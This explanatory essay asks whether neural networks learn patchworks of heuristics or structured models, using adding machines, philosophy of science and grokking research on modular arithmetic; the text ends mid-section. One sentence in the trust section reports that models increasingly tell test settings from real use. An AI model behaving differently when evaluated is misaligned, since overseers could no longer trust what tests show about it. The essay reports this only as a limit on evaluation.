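# Patchwork or structured model: is there a meaningful line between the two kinds of learning system, and how would one test it?

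## What is the difference between a patchwork and a structured model?

Two machine learning systems can reach the same answers in very different ways. A patchwork relies on many separate parts, each of which covers some cases and carries no information about the others. A structured model reuses a few connected parts across all the cases in a domain.

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of an inner model to 1943, before AI was a field, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of the world in its head and use it to try out actions before taking them. The article contrasts this with "bags of heuristics", collections of rules that each give a right or nearly right answer on a limited class of inputs, and favors the latter as a description of current chatbots. Many people disagree. In *LLMs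 and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell quotes the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who holds that a program trained to predict text ends up with a compressed, usable representation of the world behind the text.

Arithmetic is a better place to start than a chatbot, because nobody fully understands what goes on inside a chatbot.

### Two adding machines

Two machines could add whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. The first stores a table of 10,000 sums, one for each ordered pair. Given 27 and 35, it looks up row 27, column 35, and prints the entry, 62. The second adds digit by digit, the way children learn to. It adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 2, 3 and the carried 1 to get 6, so it also prints 62. Both machines are right on all 10,000 pairs, so someone who could only type in pairs and read the answers could not tell them apart.

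In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn draws the same contrast with students preparing for an arithmetic test. One memorises sums, so knowing that 7 + 5 = 12 doesn't help her with 8 + 5. Another has learned to carry. Freeborn adds a third student who can derive the carrying rule from how place value works, so the second machine is not at the top of the scale.

A single fault affects the two machines differently. Deleting one entry from the table makes 1 sum in 10,000 fail. Disabling the carry in the other machine means that each column keeps its last digit and passes nothing on, so a sum comes out right only if neither column needs a carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 add up to 9 or less, so 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25%, of the sums are still correct and the other 6,975 fail.

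Restoring the carry corrects all 6,975 sums at once. A table with 6,975 missing entries needs 6,975 separate repairs, and the 3,025 remaining entries don't help, because the machine cannot derive one entry from another.

The table can't answer 127 + 235 because it has no row for 127. To cover every pair of numbers up to 999, its builder would have to add 990,000 entries. The carrying machine can do the sum by repeating its usual step on a third column, unless its builder limited it to two columns.

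The difference between a patchwork and a structured model depends on reuse, not on whether the system looks things up or calculates. The basic version of the IBM 1620, a small scientific computer offered from 1959 to 1970, had no adding circuit. According to IBM's manual for the machine (IBM, 1965), it looked up digits in an Add table held in memory, where a mark on certain entries stood for a carry, and it could add numbers of any length that fit in memory. The 1620 was therefore a look-up machine, but it was also the carrying machine of the example, because it used one small table for every column of every sum.

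Reuse also comes in degrees. In the table of 10,000 whole sums, each entry is used in one sum. In a table of digit sums, the entry for 7 + 5 is used in 199 of the 10,000 (every sum with those digits in the units column, the tens column or both). The carry rule is used in 6,975. On the 1620, this reuse meant that changing one table entry could affect many sums. Mike Radow, who programmed one as a student, recalls in Columbia's history that a common prank was to load corrupted tables so that a friend's program would produce garbage. Snyder (2021), in *IBM 1620*, remembers a colleague who needed arithmetic in octal (base 8) and replaced the decimal tables with octal ones. For the digits 0 to 7, that switch changes 28 entries in a table of digit sums, but it would change 2,800 in a table of whole two-digit sums.

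### Fragile to what?

So far the structured machine looks fragile and the patchwork looks tough, and it is tempting to make that the definition. A small modification spoils it. Give the carrying machine three copies of the carry rule and let a majority vote decide. Break any one copy and no sum changes. If each copy fails independently one time in a hundred, at least two fail together only about three times in 10,000. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy and use it in satellites. The machine is now hard to break, and it is as structured as it ever was, with the same rule at work in every column. (Break the voter instead, and the score drops straight back to 30.25%.)

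A large loss followed by a simple repair does not prove structure either. If a single cable connects the 10,000-entry table to its printer, cutting the cable makes every sum fail at once, and one repair restores them all. Yet each entry is still independent of the others, because the cable they share holds no information about addition.

Part of the trouble is that the word "fragile" is incomplete until someone says what was disturbed and what was measured. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines the opposite, robustness, by a target that is supposed to stay stable, a modifier that someone changes, a domain of allowed changes, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it further than the tolerance. For example, the target could be the share of correct sums, with a tolerance of one percentage point. If the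 modifier is the machine's inner parts and the domain is the loss of any one of them, the table (without its cable) passes and the plain carrying machine fails. If the modifier is the length of the numbers and the domain runs up to three digits, the table fails and the carrying machine passes.

### The parts of a neural network

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks, in which one might disturb the weights or the activations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as passing data through layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and they stay fixed once the network is trained. An activation is the number a unit produces for a particular input, so it changes from input to input.

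Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly calculating how a slight change to each weight would affect the error on the training examples, then moving all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a narrower set of examples. A transformer is a network design that uses a mechanism called attention to draw more on the parts of the input that matter most for the current step. A language model is a network, now usually a transformer, trained largely to predict the next piece of a text.

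### Four things to disturb, two things to measure

A perturbation is a small change that an experimenter deliberately makes to an input or to anything inside the system. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and the inputs it now receives. For example, three-digit numbers are a distribution shift for a machine designed with only two-digit numbers in mind.

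An experimenter can also disturb the weights. The adding machines have none, but the number that the carry rule passes along is a fair substitute. Changing it from 1 to 2 makes the same 6,975 sums wrong, this time too large. Another method is ablation, which means removing or disabling a whole component to find out what the system can no longer do. Deleting the entry and disabling the carry were both ablations.

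The remaining options are to change the task, as the switch to octal did, or the environment. Mitchell describes a network trained to play the video game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. When researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels, which would probably not bother a human player, the network's scores fell sharply. Quanta Magazine reports a similar result from researchers at Harvard and MIT, whose language model gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan until they blocked 1% of the streets at random. A system that had a consistent street map and could search it would have had little trouble finding detours.

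One can measure how much the disturbance lowers performance, and whether a simple description covers the new errors. People tend to report the drop in performance because it is a single number. But that number can't distinguish the machine with the disabled carry from a table with 6,975 entries deleted at random, because both score 30.25%. The pattern of errors does distinguish them. Every wrong answer from the machine is too small by exactly 10, 100 or 110, and a patient observer could work out what had broken from a dozen of them. The table's errors have no pattern, so the only full description of the damage is a list of the deleted entries.

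### How a system improved and what it became

A system that improved by one small fix after another is not necessarily a patchwork, because how a system developed is a separate question from how the finished system is organized.

A programmer can fill the 10,000-entry table in a second by running the carrying procedure on every pair, so a general process can produce a patchwork. Local fixes can also produce the carrying machine. Another programmer might start with a machine that ignores carries. When a user complains that 27 + 35 came out as 52, the programmer adds a line that carries the 1 from the units to the tens. When another user complains that 60 + 70 came out as 30, the programmer makes the line apply to every column.

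Freeborn argues that gradient descent, which proceeds by small steps, can produce either a patchwork or a structured model. Freeborn expects a patchwork by default, because a large network can fit its training examples in many ways, small steps tend to reach a collection of local fits before a general rule, and once the training error is as low as it will go, the basic procedure does not push the network towards a tidier solution. But in one case Freeborn discusses, a small transformer first memorised sums that wrap around like hours on a clock and then, under a constant penalty on large weights, came to compute them all by one method. If Freeborn is right, the training history gives some reason to expect a patchwork, but one still has to examine the trained network to find out.

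### Why it matters for trust

The difference matters for the cases that nobody checked. Suppose an inspector tries 300 of the 10,000 sums, chosen at random. A table with one missing entry has a 97% chance of passing, while a carrying machine with a disabled carry has about a 0.25% chance of getting even the first five right. Because faults in a shared part show up quickly, a clean run on a structured machine is good evidence about the sums the inspector skipped. A correct answer from the table is evidence only about that one entry. The inspector needs to know which kind of machine is being tested before deciding how much a clean run is worth, and the run itself does not show which kind it is. Even a structured machine can fail outside the tested range. For example, a carrying machine capped at two columns would pass every test on two-digit numbers and still fail on 127 + 235.

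Real systems have failed in ways that fit the worry. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions well when they resembled its training images. Its builders then noticed that it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. In their data, rulers and malignant lesions tended to appear together. Freiesleben and Grote cite a system that had matched certified ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand because of the lighting in which staff had taken them. The ruler is a clear case of a heuristic, but the lighting is a less clear one, since a structured model would also fail on a bad enough photograph.

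The most capable general-purpose systems have far too many possible inputs to sample the way one samples sums. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system might do, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which further weakens the evidence from a test that finds no problems. Anyone who relies on such a system outside the tested cases is therefore assuming something about what is inside it.

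## Can the difference be defined precisely?

The table and the carrying machine give the same 10,000 answers, so a definition that separates them has to refer to how they produce those answers. Philosophers of science faced the same problem with theories long before it arose with neural networks, because a short law and a long list can imply the same observations.

### Few patterns, many conclusions

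Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification* (1981) developed the view that to explain something is to unify it with other things. His *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) described the aim as a trade-off between using few patterns of argument and deriving many conclusions. Newton's laws do well by this standard, since one set of equations covers cannonballs, planets and tides. So does the carrying machine, which gets 10,000 sums from one procedure.

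The table seems to do badly, though its builder could reply that it also follows a single pattern: find the row, find the column, print the entry. Kitcher excluded patterns that would work equally well with any statement as the conclusion. Otherwise, someone could "explain" any fact by saying that God wanted it and that whatever God wants happens. The look-up pattern has the same flaw, because a table full of wrong sums would print those by the same steps.

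*Unification* (Votsis, 2015) reports an objection from Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert. A theory on which God decides only the weather escapes the exclusion, since most statements no longer fit it. A table whose slots hold only numbers from 0 to 198 would escape for the same reason. So the exclusion probably has to be a matter of degree, depending on how much a pattern restricts its own conclusions.

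It is also unclear what counts as one rule. Wesley Salmon pointed out that Newton's law of gravitation can be split into three laws: one for pairs of astronomical bodies, one for pairs of smaller bodies and one for mixed pairs. The carrying rule splits just as easily into a rule for the units and a rule for the tens.

Votsis measures how much the parts of a hypothesis support each other, instead of counting laws. A hypothesis is "monstrous", after Frankenstein's monster, to the extent that its parts don't support each other. One example joins three truths: 8497 is not a prime number, the far side of the moon is not flat, and Elizabeth I was crowned on a Sunday. Evidence for any one of them doesn't support the other two. Two parts are disconnected if nothing that follows from one changes the probability of anything that follows from the other, and if their consequences never combine to yield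 an elementary fact that neither yields alone. Votsis defines unification as one minus the proportion of disconnected pairs over every way of dividing the hypothesis's content. The score can fall anywhere from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on choosing one way to divide the hypothesis.

This measure gives the two adding machines the same score. Votsis insists that a long list describing each raven individually as black is exactly as unified as a general statement with the same content, and the table and the carrying machine both give the same 10,000 sums. That is reasonable for theories, but for machines one has to apply the idea to the parts rather than the answers. Freeborn does this, and calls a network monstrous if each of its responses depends only on training data specific to that response.

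On this reading, two sums are connected if the machine getting one right is a reason to expect it to get the other right. No pair of sums is connected in the table, while every pair is connected in the carrying machine. In a mixed machine that carries when the first number is below 50 and looks up the other sums, about a quarter of all pairs are connected.

Votsis admits that nobody has all the probabilities that the full measure requires. In neural networks, gradients are easier to measure and can serve as a substitute. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hallmark of memorisation: the network gets its training examples right, but their gradients are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). An example's gradient is the direction in which moving the weights changes the network's answer to that example fastest. If two gradients are orthogonal, a small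 training step on one example leaves the answer to the other almost unchanged, just as correcting one entry in the table leaves the other 9,999 alone. Gradients that line up are less reliable evidence against memorisation, because they can also line up for unrelated inputs, and then training on one interferes with the other.

### Are patchworks the default?

Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is the claim that deep learning systems typically understand their domains in disconnected pieces. It rests on three reasons: patchworks are available, training reaches them first, and they are stable. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

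The evidence that patchworks are available comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which networks learned randomly assigned labels for every image in a training set. No general rule could have predicted these labels, so the networks must have stored them case by case. The evidence that training finds patchworks first comes from shortcut learning, for example when a network sorts images by texture or background instead of the shape of the object. The claim that patchworks are stable, because training stops changing the network once the error is low, is more of an argument than an experimental finding.

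According to Freeborn's conditionality thesis, a network will usually overcome this and unify a domain only under sustained pressure towards simpler solutions, and only if the domain has a simple regularity that the network can represent. The format of the inputs may matter too. Freeborn doubts that making networks larger would help by itself.

Training on random labels shows what networks can do when there is nothing to unify, which is weak evidence about what they do with real labels. Freeborn's longer paper, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), reports a general consensus that successful networks devote only a small part of their capacity to direct memorisation. It also mentions that ordinary training methods may favour simpler solutions. If they do, training already provides some of the pressure towards unification that is supposed to be missing.

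Shortcut learning also seems to be better evidence that networks learn the wrong rule than that they learn many unconnected ones. A network that labels every photograph by its background applies one rule across its whole domain. The rule will fail on photographs taken elsewhere, but the network still reuses it, and reuse is what makes a model structured. Freeborn even notes that shortcuts compress the data.

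A more radical argument is that every network of a common type is a patchwork. These networks use units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a flat (linear) function in each, so its output is a surface of flat facets, like a geodesic dome. Freeborn trained a small one on a doughnut-shaped surface. The surface it learned consisted entirely of flat facets, although it had exactly one hole.

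Freeborn replies that a model can track a regularity without using the same mathematics as its target. A more direct reply is to count parameters. The doughnut network has 4,481 adjustable numbers. A flat function of three coordinates takes four numbers to specify, so 4,481 numbers could specify at most 1,120 independent facets. But the 64 units in the network's first layer alone can cut the space into as many as 43,745 regions. If the network uses anything like that many, its facets share weights, and changing one weight moves many of them together. A ReLU network may still be a patchwork, but its flat facets don't prove it, because they describe only the shape of the output, and reuse depends on how the weights produce that shape.

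### Counting bits

Freeborn also uses a definition with numbers in it, which comes from information theory. Suppose someone wants to send the data D to a colleague in as few bits as possible. The sender can first send a rule H, which takes L(H) bits, and then the corrections to the rule's mistakes, which take L(D|H) bits. The rule offers real compression if

L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D),

where L(D) is the cost of simply listing the data.

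Let D be the 10,000 sums in a fixed order. Each is one of 199 numbers, so listing them takes 10,000 × log₂(199), or about 76,000 bits. The table is that list, so sending it as the rule leaves no errors to correct but saves no bits. The carrying machine also leaves no errors, but it needs only 100 digit sums, each one of 19 numbers. These take 100 × log₂(19), or about 425 bits, plus a short program for working through the columns and carrying.

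The machine with the disabled carry falls in between. Identifying the 6,975 sums it gets wrong takes about 8,800 bits, and listing the right answers to them takes another 53,000, for a total of roughly 62,000. But a sender who notices that every wrong answer is too small by 10, 100 or 110 can correct the errors with 11,000 bits instead of 53,000, reducing the total to about 20,000.

The figure depends on both the code and the programming language. In a language with addition built in, one line produces all 10,000 sums, while a language without it needs a longer program. For two general-purpose languages, the difference in program length is at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But that translator could easily be longer than a rule of a few hundred bits.

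How fast a system's description grows is a safer criterion than its total length. For numbers up to 999, the full table takes about 11 million bits, while the digit table still takes 425 bits. Freeborn suggests a test of this kind, under which a system is doing more than memorising if its description does not grow in proportion to the number of examples.

We also have to specify whether we are describing the table's contents or how the machine stores them. The shortest description of the contents is the carrying program, because that program can print the table. The table takes 76,000 bits only if we count the entries as the machine stores them.

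Copies cause a similar problem. A program could have 100 separate copies of the carrying rule, one for each first number. A good compressor would store the rule once, with an instruction to repeat it, so the program would look almost as compact as the carrying machine. Yet a fault in one copy would affect only the sums with that first number, and repairing it would not change the other 99 copies.

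Nobody can compute the exact figure for a real network, because no general procedure finds the shortest description of arbitrary data. A measurement gives only an upper limit. The weights of the doughnut network take about 143,000 bits at 32 bits each, although a short formula with two radii defines the whole surface. The only way to find out how many of those bits matter is to round or remove some and check what happens.

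A short description can also be wrong about new cases. If the data contained only the 3,025 sums without a carry, the shortest rule would leave out carrying and fail on all the other sums.

### Hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 2011 that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details stops them from accounting for the facts. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) bases a definition of understanding on this idea. It defines an explanation as a set of interdependent conjectures, and the harder they are to vary, the greater the understanding. A good model can therefore seem fragile, because changing one part undermines the whole explanation. The table is easy to vary, since anyone can change one entry and keep the rest.

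But Thomas also wants models whose mechanisms an engineer can edit one at a time without changing the others. The companion paper, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), sets out a mathematical framework for such edits and leaves experiments to later work.

A model can have parts that are easy to replace and still be hard to vary, meaning that it is hard to change without losing its fit to the facts. The IBM 1620's decimal table, for example, was easy to swap for an octal one, but the machine then no longer gave decimal sums.

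*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) turns Deutsch's phrase into a score for neural networks and calls solutions that score badly "patchwork". The score needs data from at least two environments, A and B, such as two hospitals or two cameras. It is based on all the weight settings that one can reach from a trained network without noticeably changing the error on A. The solution's inconsistency is the largest gap between the errors on A and B among those settings (and likewise with A and B exchanged). A large gap means that the weights can change so that the network still does well on A but does badly on B.

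For the adding machines, let A be the sums whose first number is below 50, and B the rest. In the table, one can scramble all 5,000 entries for B without changing A, so the inconsistency is as large as possible. For the sums in A, the carrying machine uses every digit sum in the units column and also uses the carry, so any change that causes errors in B also causes errors in A.

The machine with three copies of the carry rule gets the same good score, because breaking one copy harms neither A nor B, and breaking two harms both. A model can therefore be hard to vary without being easy to break, so "fragile by design" is the wrong summary of Deutsch's idea.

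Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate the idea with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner has marked the solutions with red arrows in one book and written them by hand in the other. A student can learn to read the arrows and the handwriting, or can learn chess. Either approach solves the puzzles in these two books, but only learning chess lets the student solve the puzzles in a third book.

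Ordinary training averages the gradients from all the environments, so it accepts a change that helps with just one of them. Parascandolo and colleagues tried changing a weight only when its gradients from enough of the environments had the same sign. With this rule, their networks no longer memorised randomly labelled images, and in another experiment they did better on unseen levels of the video game CoinRun. These results are some evidence that the idea is useful. However, the score depends on how someone divides the data into environments, and with a single environment every solution is perfectly consistent.

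In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos applied a related standard to repairs, treating a change to a theory as ad hoc if it predicted nothing new beyond the anomaly that prompted it. If a user complains about 27 + 35 on the machine that ignores carries, an exception for that pair corrects one sum, while a line that carries from the units to the tens corrects 2,025, including 2,024 that nobody had complained about.

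Lakatos also criticized theories that keep predicting new facts through a series of unconnected repairs. A line of code that carries only when the first number is 27 corrects 76 sums, so it makes plenty of new predictions. With a similar line for every first number, the machine would get all 10,000 sums right, but it would be the program with 100 copies again. New predictions show that a repair works beyond the case that prompted it, but the repairs may still be unrelated.

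### States that the network uses

Even thorough tests of behaviour cannot remove the need to look inside a system, because a large enough lookup table can match any finite range of behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse like a person while only looking up its replies.

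The practical answer to Block is that a plain list of answers would be too large to build. A table of sums for all pairs of 20-digit numbers needs 10⁴⁰ entries, and even with one silicon atom per entry it would weigh more than 400 billion tonnes. A desktop machine that reliably adds such numbers is not using that table. It could still be using a patchwork of rules, so good behaviour is evidence against a plain list but doesn't define a structured model.

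Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, therefore define a world model by what happens inside the network, so a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a look-up table does not have one. A network contains a world model if a simple function can compute a simplified version of the state of the world from the network's activations. The investigator has to decide in advance which functions count as simple. A simple function could return the value of a single unit or a weighted sum of many units.

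Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute the same state from the input, and "emergent" only if no such function could compute it from the output. It is "causal" only if the state accounts for some aspect of the network's behavior.

Halfway through 27 + 35, the carrying machine holds the finished digit 2, a carried 1, and the digits 2 and 3 that it has yet to add. Suppose that each has its own wire. Together they determine the answer, and changing the carried 1 to 0 turns 62 into 52, so the state is causal. The answer doesn't reveal the state, because 30 + 32 is also 62 and involves no carry, so the state is emergent. Whether it is learned depends on which operations on the input count as simple. No single input digit reveals the carry, but adding the units digits and checking whether the total is above 9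 does. If that operation counts as simple, the carry does not count as learned.

If the table has 10,000 wires, one for each entry, none of them represents the carry. An investigator who allows weighted sums can still "find" the carry by adding up the 4,500 wires whose pairs produce a carry in the units column. To expose this, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the network's first stage with a random function and checking whether an equally simple readout still works. For the table it would, because any assignment of pairs to wires works equally well, so the carry came from the investigator's choice of which wires to add up.

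A clearer case is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Setting that unit to one made the network write positive text, and setting it to zero made it write negative text. Li and colleagues count this as a causal world model of the reviewer's mood, although the mood alone rarely determines the next character.

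They suspect that general-purpose systems contain, at best, local world models, which work for only some states of the world. They also count approximate models as world models, and think many networks combine a world model with assorted heuristics. These allowances are sensible, but they mean a network can have a world model and still be largely a patchwork.

### A category or a scale?

Of these definitions, only the one for world models gives a yes-or-no answer, while unification, description length and consistency all come in degrees. Even the world-model definition requires someone to choose first which state to look for, which readouts count as simple and how close an approximation has to be.

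A better formula seems unlikely to produce a sharp line. An engineer can get from the table to the carrying machine in 100 steps, each time deleting one row of stored sums and using the carrying procedure for sums that start with that row's number. Each step saves about 760 bits, except the first, which also has to add the procedure. The answers never change, and no single step seems to turn a patchwork into a structured model. In the terms of Li and colleagues, after each step the machine has a local model that covers one more row. Trained networks might still cluster near the two ends, but only measurements of actual networks could show that.

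All the definitions also depend on a set of tasks. Freeborn accepts that whether a change to an input preserves its structure depends on the investigator's interests. What counts as one domain also depends on them. A calculator with a carrying circuit for addition and a separate stored list of products is a structured model of addition, but as a model of arithmetic it is mostly a patchwork. Once someone has chosen the tasks and the parts to examine, much less depends on their judgment. For example, whether a fault in one part spoils 1 sum or 6,975 depends on how the machine is built.

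## Has a network been seen to move from patches to structure?

Researchers have watched small networks move from patches to structure while learning modular arithmetic, and they understand the end result in unusual detail. Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12.

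Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of a table of arithmetic results modulo 97 and tested them on the rest. Each number had its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. In their best-known run, on division with half the table, the network got nearly all its training cases right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the unseen cases until step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late success grokking.

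The accuracy figures suggest that a table with gaps turned into something that could fill the gaps. They don't reveal what that something was.

### Adding with angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the training examples push it back up. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

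The finished network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the angle for the number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by its cosine and sine. It then combines the angles for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it combines these two results with the cosine and sine of wc to give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). A cosine peaks at 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only when c is the right remainder. The network does this for five frequencies at once, adds up each candidate's scores, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

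On a clock face with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 becomes 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 5 becomes 150 degrees, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The identities give a cosine of −0.433 + 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, so c = 3 scores 1.

But 2 and 4 score 0.87, close to the right answer's 1. At k = 5 each hour is 150 degrees, which puts neighbouring hours far apart, and 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores for k = 1, 3 and 5 gives 3 for the right answer, −3 for the opposite hour (9), and 0 for the other ten. The extra frequencies matter even more modulo 113, where the best wrong answer scores 0.998 with only one frequency.

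### How well does the evidence support this?

Nanda and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the network's representation of the 113 numbers, and the later stages used five of those. A weighted sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

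A formula can fit a network's output without describing how the network works, so the ablations are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores substantially raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so they were slightly harmful. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the hidden units' activity that carry the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

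The network therefore uses a few connected parts for all 12,769 sums, which makes it a structured model of addition modulo 113. It doesn't model addition in general because it has no symbol for any number above 112, much as a carrying machine with two columns has no place for a third digit.

### A slow change behind a sudden jump

Nanda and colleagues also examined the network at earlier points in training, using what they call progress measures. One is the loss on the training sums after the five frequencies are removed. If the network has only memorised those sums, removing the frequencies should raise the loss only slightly. Another is how well the network does with only the five frequencies kept.

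For the first 1,400 passes, the network fitted its training sums without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the loss stayed flat on both the training sums and the unseen ones, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage. The sudden improvement on unseen sums came later, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while the weights shrank sharply. By then the general method was already in place, and the network was losing the memorised answers that had interfered with it.

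A limitation of these measures is that researchers need the finished network to know which five frequencies to remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' inner workings, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. It describes grokking as the controlled setting in which they have demonstrated such measures most completely. Nanda and colleagues concede that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

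Later work finds the same gradual build-up using other methods. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on division modulo 97. It fitted its training cases in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the unseen ones. Plots of its units' responses show fuzzy, partial versions of the final regular patterns well before about step 79,000.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (*Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, 2026) trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and chose in advance which stretch of training to examine. During that stretch, the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a new output layer to each network's internal features, using only the training sums. The new layer reached 90% on unseen sums more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did, so the features were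 good enough for 90% accuracy long before the network's own output layer used them well.

This weakens Freeborn's argument that a patchwork is stable once the error is low, because the networks got every training sum right throughout that period and still reorganised. But Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a training method that takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so a flat loss could not stop the weights from changing. In plain gradient descent, the steps shrink with the gradient.

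### Why would a network give up answers that work?

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer the most thoroughly tested explanation. They suppose that a memorising circuit and a general circuit compete inside the network. A circuit is the set of components that contributes most to the network's output on a task. Once all the training answers are right, the network can still lower its loss by raising the scores of those answers, which takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training gradually favours whichever circuit produces large scores from small weights. The general circuit is better at this but forms more slowly, which is why generalisation is delayed.

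A memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general circuit already covers it. There should therefore be a critical training-set size below which memorising is more efficient. This parallels the test of how fast a system's description grows.

The theory predicted two effects that nobody had reported, and Varma and colleagues then observed both. In the first, which they call ungrokking, a network that has already grokked returns to memorising and fails on unseen sums when it is trained further on a set well below the critical size. In the second, a network trained on a set near the critical size ends up using both circuits, and one such network levelled off at 83% on unseen sums. I find ungrokking more telling because it involves only removing examples. The remaining examples still fit the general rule, but the network stops using that rule once memorising them is more efficient.

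Power and colleagues had already trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the networks had 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the median training time by 40–50%. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data the delay disappears, and the losses on training sums and unseen sums fall together.

The task must also have a regularity that the network can find. Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table, though more training might have changed that. They did learn a rule that is itself a small patchwork, dividing x by y when y is odd and subtracting y from x when y is even.

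### Grokking without weight decay

Freeborn cites Power and colleagues for the claim that without weight decay the network would go on memorising indefinitely, but they report in their appendix that their million-step run used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, did not grok without some form of regularisation, meaning any added pressure towards simpler solutions.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these failures to rounding. Once a network has fitted its training sums, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, which changes its confidence but not its answers. Eventually the right answer's score becomes far larger than the others. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything much smaller than a ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss is zero, the useful part of the gradient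 vanishes, and learning stops.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Their networks then grokked without weight decay, while the weights grew substantially. When they instead removed the part of each training step that only scales up the scores, the networks generalised without the long delay. If this account is right, weight decay helps partly by keeping the scores small enough for learning to continue.

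Weight decay still has a large effect where people use it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found it to be the dominant factor, though only within a limited range of strengths. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a formula that predicts that, when decay is weak, halving its strength doubles the delay before generalisation. The delays Kim measured in modular addition scaled as predicted. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats weight decay as a threshold for the wave-like structure to form. But *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which late generalisation needs no weight decay, so a threshold in one set-up does not apply in general. Freeborn's claim that unification needs sustained pressure towards simplicity is consistent with these results only if ordinary training sometimes supplies that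 pressure itself.

Late success is also a poor sign of a move from patches to structure. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, where the model is a single weighted sum throughout and has no patches to reorganise. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of task where Power and colleagues had discovered it. Prieto and colleagues eliminated it by changing only the input format. When they gave each number a random 14-bit code, accuracy on training and unseen sums rose together.

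### Clocks and pizzas

Even on modular addition, networks do not all seem to learn the same mechanism. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the name "clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues found, and reports a second method, the "pizza", in similar networks that added modulo 59. The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs.

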